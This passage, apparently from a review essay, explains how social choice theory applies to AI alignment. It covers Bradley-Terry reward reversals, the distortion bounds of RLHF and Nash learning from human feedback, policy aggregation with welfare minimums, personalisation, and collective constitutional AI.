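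Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, tried to keep the usual method. They found that more flexible rewards do not prevent reversals, which can occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. But weighted sums of features satisfy the Pareto condition if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two responses is the same in every pair. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the distances vary. Even with ideal data, the reward can go against a consistent set of majority preferences.

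Hollender and Kraiczy argue that these reversals matter even though large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, because the "voters" can be principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which often agree about a pair of responses. A reversal then gives the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that, on artificial and real data, violated the Pareto condition and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit did, though it didn't eliminate the violations.

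Giving the reward model more features can't remove disagreement between people. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. A reward model that can't tell x from z must predict an even split between them. One that can distinguish all three still can't reward x above y, y above z, and z above x. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's error into error from responses it can't distinguish and error from preferences that no single reward can fit. They measured both kinds on artificial data and on three sets of real preferences (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench). As they added features, the first kind fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. In principle, more features can't make the best possible fit worse,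 because the reward doesn't have to depend on them, but they won't help much once most of the error is of the second kind.

### What comparisons reveal about welfare

If half of the annotators choose x over y, all of the annotators may be indifferent and choosing at random, or half may love x while the other half love y. With one comparison per person, developers can't distinguish these cases. A second comparison can help if it tests the same trade-off. People who choose at random will favour the same side in both comparisons only half the time, while people with strong preferences will nearly always do so.

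Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, if preferences depend linearly on known features and some other conditions hold, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences in the population. Developers could then maximise the Nash product, or protect the people who are worst off, instead of maximising the sum. To do this, they must record which answers came from the same person. Response times may also help, since people tend to take longer over close decisions.

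Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out the distortion, or worst-case loss of welfare, of methods that use only ordinary comparisons. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that someone who values response x more than response y by g chooses x with probability σ(ηg). Here σ is the logistic function, and η measures how consistently people choose the response they prefer. If η is 10, a person chooses x 73% of the time when g is 0.1, and almost always when g is 1.

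Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 10, and 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but the probability of choosing a response can't exceed 100%, so the minority's choices are only about 20 times as far from an even split as the majority's. Since the majority is also about 20 times as large, every comparison splits the population equally. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but if each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response it is. In general, when η is large and there are many responses, every method that uses one comparison per person has a distortion of at least about η/2.

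RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for changing the model, its distortion grows at least as fast as η and at most about as fast as η²/4. These bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because their inconsistency is the only evidence of how much they care. The bounds also rely on comparing people's welfare, because they assume that a utility of 1 means the same for everybody.

With a penalty or a fixed limit on how far training can move the model from its original behavior, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Suppose the original model gives responses a and b equally often and hardly ever gives c, and the limit lets training shift probability only between a and b. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but 0.02% of people value b at 1 and the others at 0. If η is 10, this minority makes b beat c slightly more often than a does. If annotators see c 30,000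 times as often as either a or b, comparisons with c determine the rewards, so b gets a higher reward than a. RLHF then makes the model almost always answer with b, although a is worth 500 times as much on average.

This case is extreme because the annotators mostly judge a response that the model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the model's own responses. A similar problem may affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. Its top model may be much less useful on average than another ranked model. The ranking can also depend on which pairs users see, which is a particular concern because the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

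### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game rather than fitting a reward function. Two models respond to the same prompt, and each is scored by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. The aim is to find a model that no other model beats on average.

For one prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery, so on the 55 ballots the model would answer with E instead of D. Language models already choose their responses partly at random, so they can follow a lottery without a separate draw. When there are too many possible responses to list, developers approximate the solution by training the model against versions of itself.

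Gölz and colleagues proved that this method's distortion is only about η/2 for large η, which matches the lower bound for methods that use one comparison per person. Let U be the average utility of the trained model and U* that of the best possible model. The trained model must win at least half the time on average against the best one, because no rival beats it. The shape of σ implies that its win rate exceeds one half by at most (η/4)U − cU*, where c = σ(η) − 1/2 is close to 1/2 when η is large. Since the excess can't be negative, U*/U is at most η/(4c), or about η/2. The same argument works if both models have to stay equally close to the original, so the guarantee still holds under the penalty that can ruin RLHF.

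Even with an optimal guarantee, the model might achieve only a fifth of the possible welfare when η = 10. As with any maximal lottery, a lasting majority gets its way every time. Exact clones of a response do no harm, but near-copies, however close, can change how often the model gives the other responses. The case for Nash learning over RLHF is strongest when developers have only anonymous comparisons and can't control which pairs annotators see.

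### Keeping people's preferences separate

If developers know which annotator made each choice, they can estimate each person's preferences separately instead of pooling the choices. They can then assess how good the model's overall behaviour would be for each person, an approach known as policy aggregation. This lets them offset a response someone dislikes on one prompt with responses that person prefers on others.

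Wojtowicz and colleagues used this approach to set limits on harm. They studied choices that 2,387 people made between chatbot responses in the Community Alignment dataset. They described the responses with 15 features and estimated how much each person cared about each feature. They then measured how well off different training methods would leave each person, compared with a model that chose between two responses at random. Maximising total welfare, RLHF, and a model that imitates random dictatorship all left some people worse off than random choice did.

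The remedy was to maximise total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. This is mathematically equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The guarantee removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people. The results are predictions from estimated preferences, so they don't show how satisfied anyone would be with the finished model. People could also exaggerate how badly a response would affect them to get more weight.

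A less detailed approach is to train several reward models. Developers can group annotators by background or by the pattern of their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. Alternatively, they can look for a small set of weighted reward models that reproduces how annotators split, so that if 60% of annotators prefer x to y, models with 60% of the total weight score x higher. The finished system might pick one of these models at random for each answer, or show several answers side by side. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests choosing the answers with a committee rule and presenting them as a list. This suits a contested political question, where a single answer would leave out somebody's main concern. It is less useful when the system has to take a single action, such as deciding whether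 to send an email.

Personalisation gives each user their own reward. Few people will answer hundreds of questions, so developers usually assume that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few common patterns, and estimate that mixture from a handful of choices. If an answer affects only the user, personalisation avoids the need for a compromise between users. But a user's preferences can't settle whether the system should help them harass somebody else. Personalised answers may also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, so some researchers want limits on personalisation.

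### Public input on written principles

Developers can also ask people for general principles instead of judgements about particular responses. In constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A language model revises its responses to follow them, then judges pairs of responses by them in place of human annotators. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in what they called a "fairly ad-hoc way". In 2024, Saffron Huang and colleagues used input from the public to choose them, and called this approach collective constitutional AI.

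Principles are easier to read and debate than thousands of comparisons, and people who would never work as annotators can comment on them. But somebody has to combine the public's suggestions, and majorities can support principles that conflict, as in judgement aggregation. For example, a majority might want the system to answer every medical question and also never to give advice that could be dangerous without a doctor. The principles don't specify which should give way in a particular case, so the model that applies them has considerable discretion. Developers could ask the public about such conflicts directly, with examples, but this would bring back some of the comparisons that the principles were meant to replace.

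### The debate over using social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should deliberately use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve answers to factual questions by drawing on more varied knowledge, and make more people willing to accept the result. They also think it would keep developers from repeating old mistakes. The link between RLHF and the Borda count is good evidence for this last point, since social choice theorists had long known that clones can change a Borda winner.

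One objection is that preferences are poor evidence of what people value. An annotator who picks the more flattering of two answers may not think that flattery is good, and a quick click doesn't show whether they would stand by the choice after thinking about it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people affected. This is a strong objection to treating annotators' clicks as votes, but a weaker one to social choice in general, because people will also disagree about the right standards for a medical assistant or a tutor and will need a way to reach a decision. Social choice methods can also combine judgements, grades or approvals of whole policies.

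It is also unsettled who should count as a voter. Many projects have recruited annotators through crowd-work sites such as Mechanical Turk, but nobody elected those workers to represent a system's users or the other people it affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They add that small children and animals may need others to speak for them. These methods help once we know whose interests are at stake, but they don't determine whether a system used worldwide should give equal weight to every user, every country or every person it might affect.

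Finally, the developer usually chooses the rule. A company could try several defensible rules on the same data, adopt the one whose results it prefers, and then describe those results as the will of its users. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting the weights and minimum levels gives power to whoever sets them, and they do not say who that should be. They add that RLHF already gives some people more weight than others through the choice of annotators, without anyone having to defend it. A developer can make this abuse harder by announcing the rule before collecting the data and letting outsiders rerun the count, but people who had no say in choosing the rule can still reasonably object to it.
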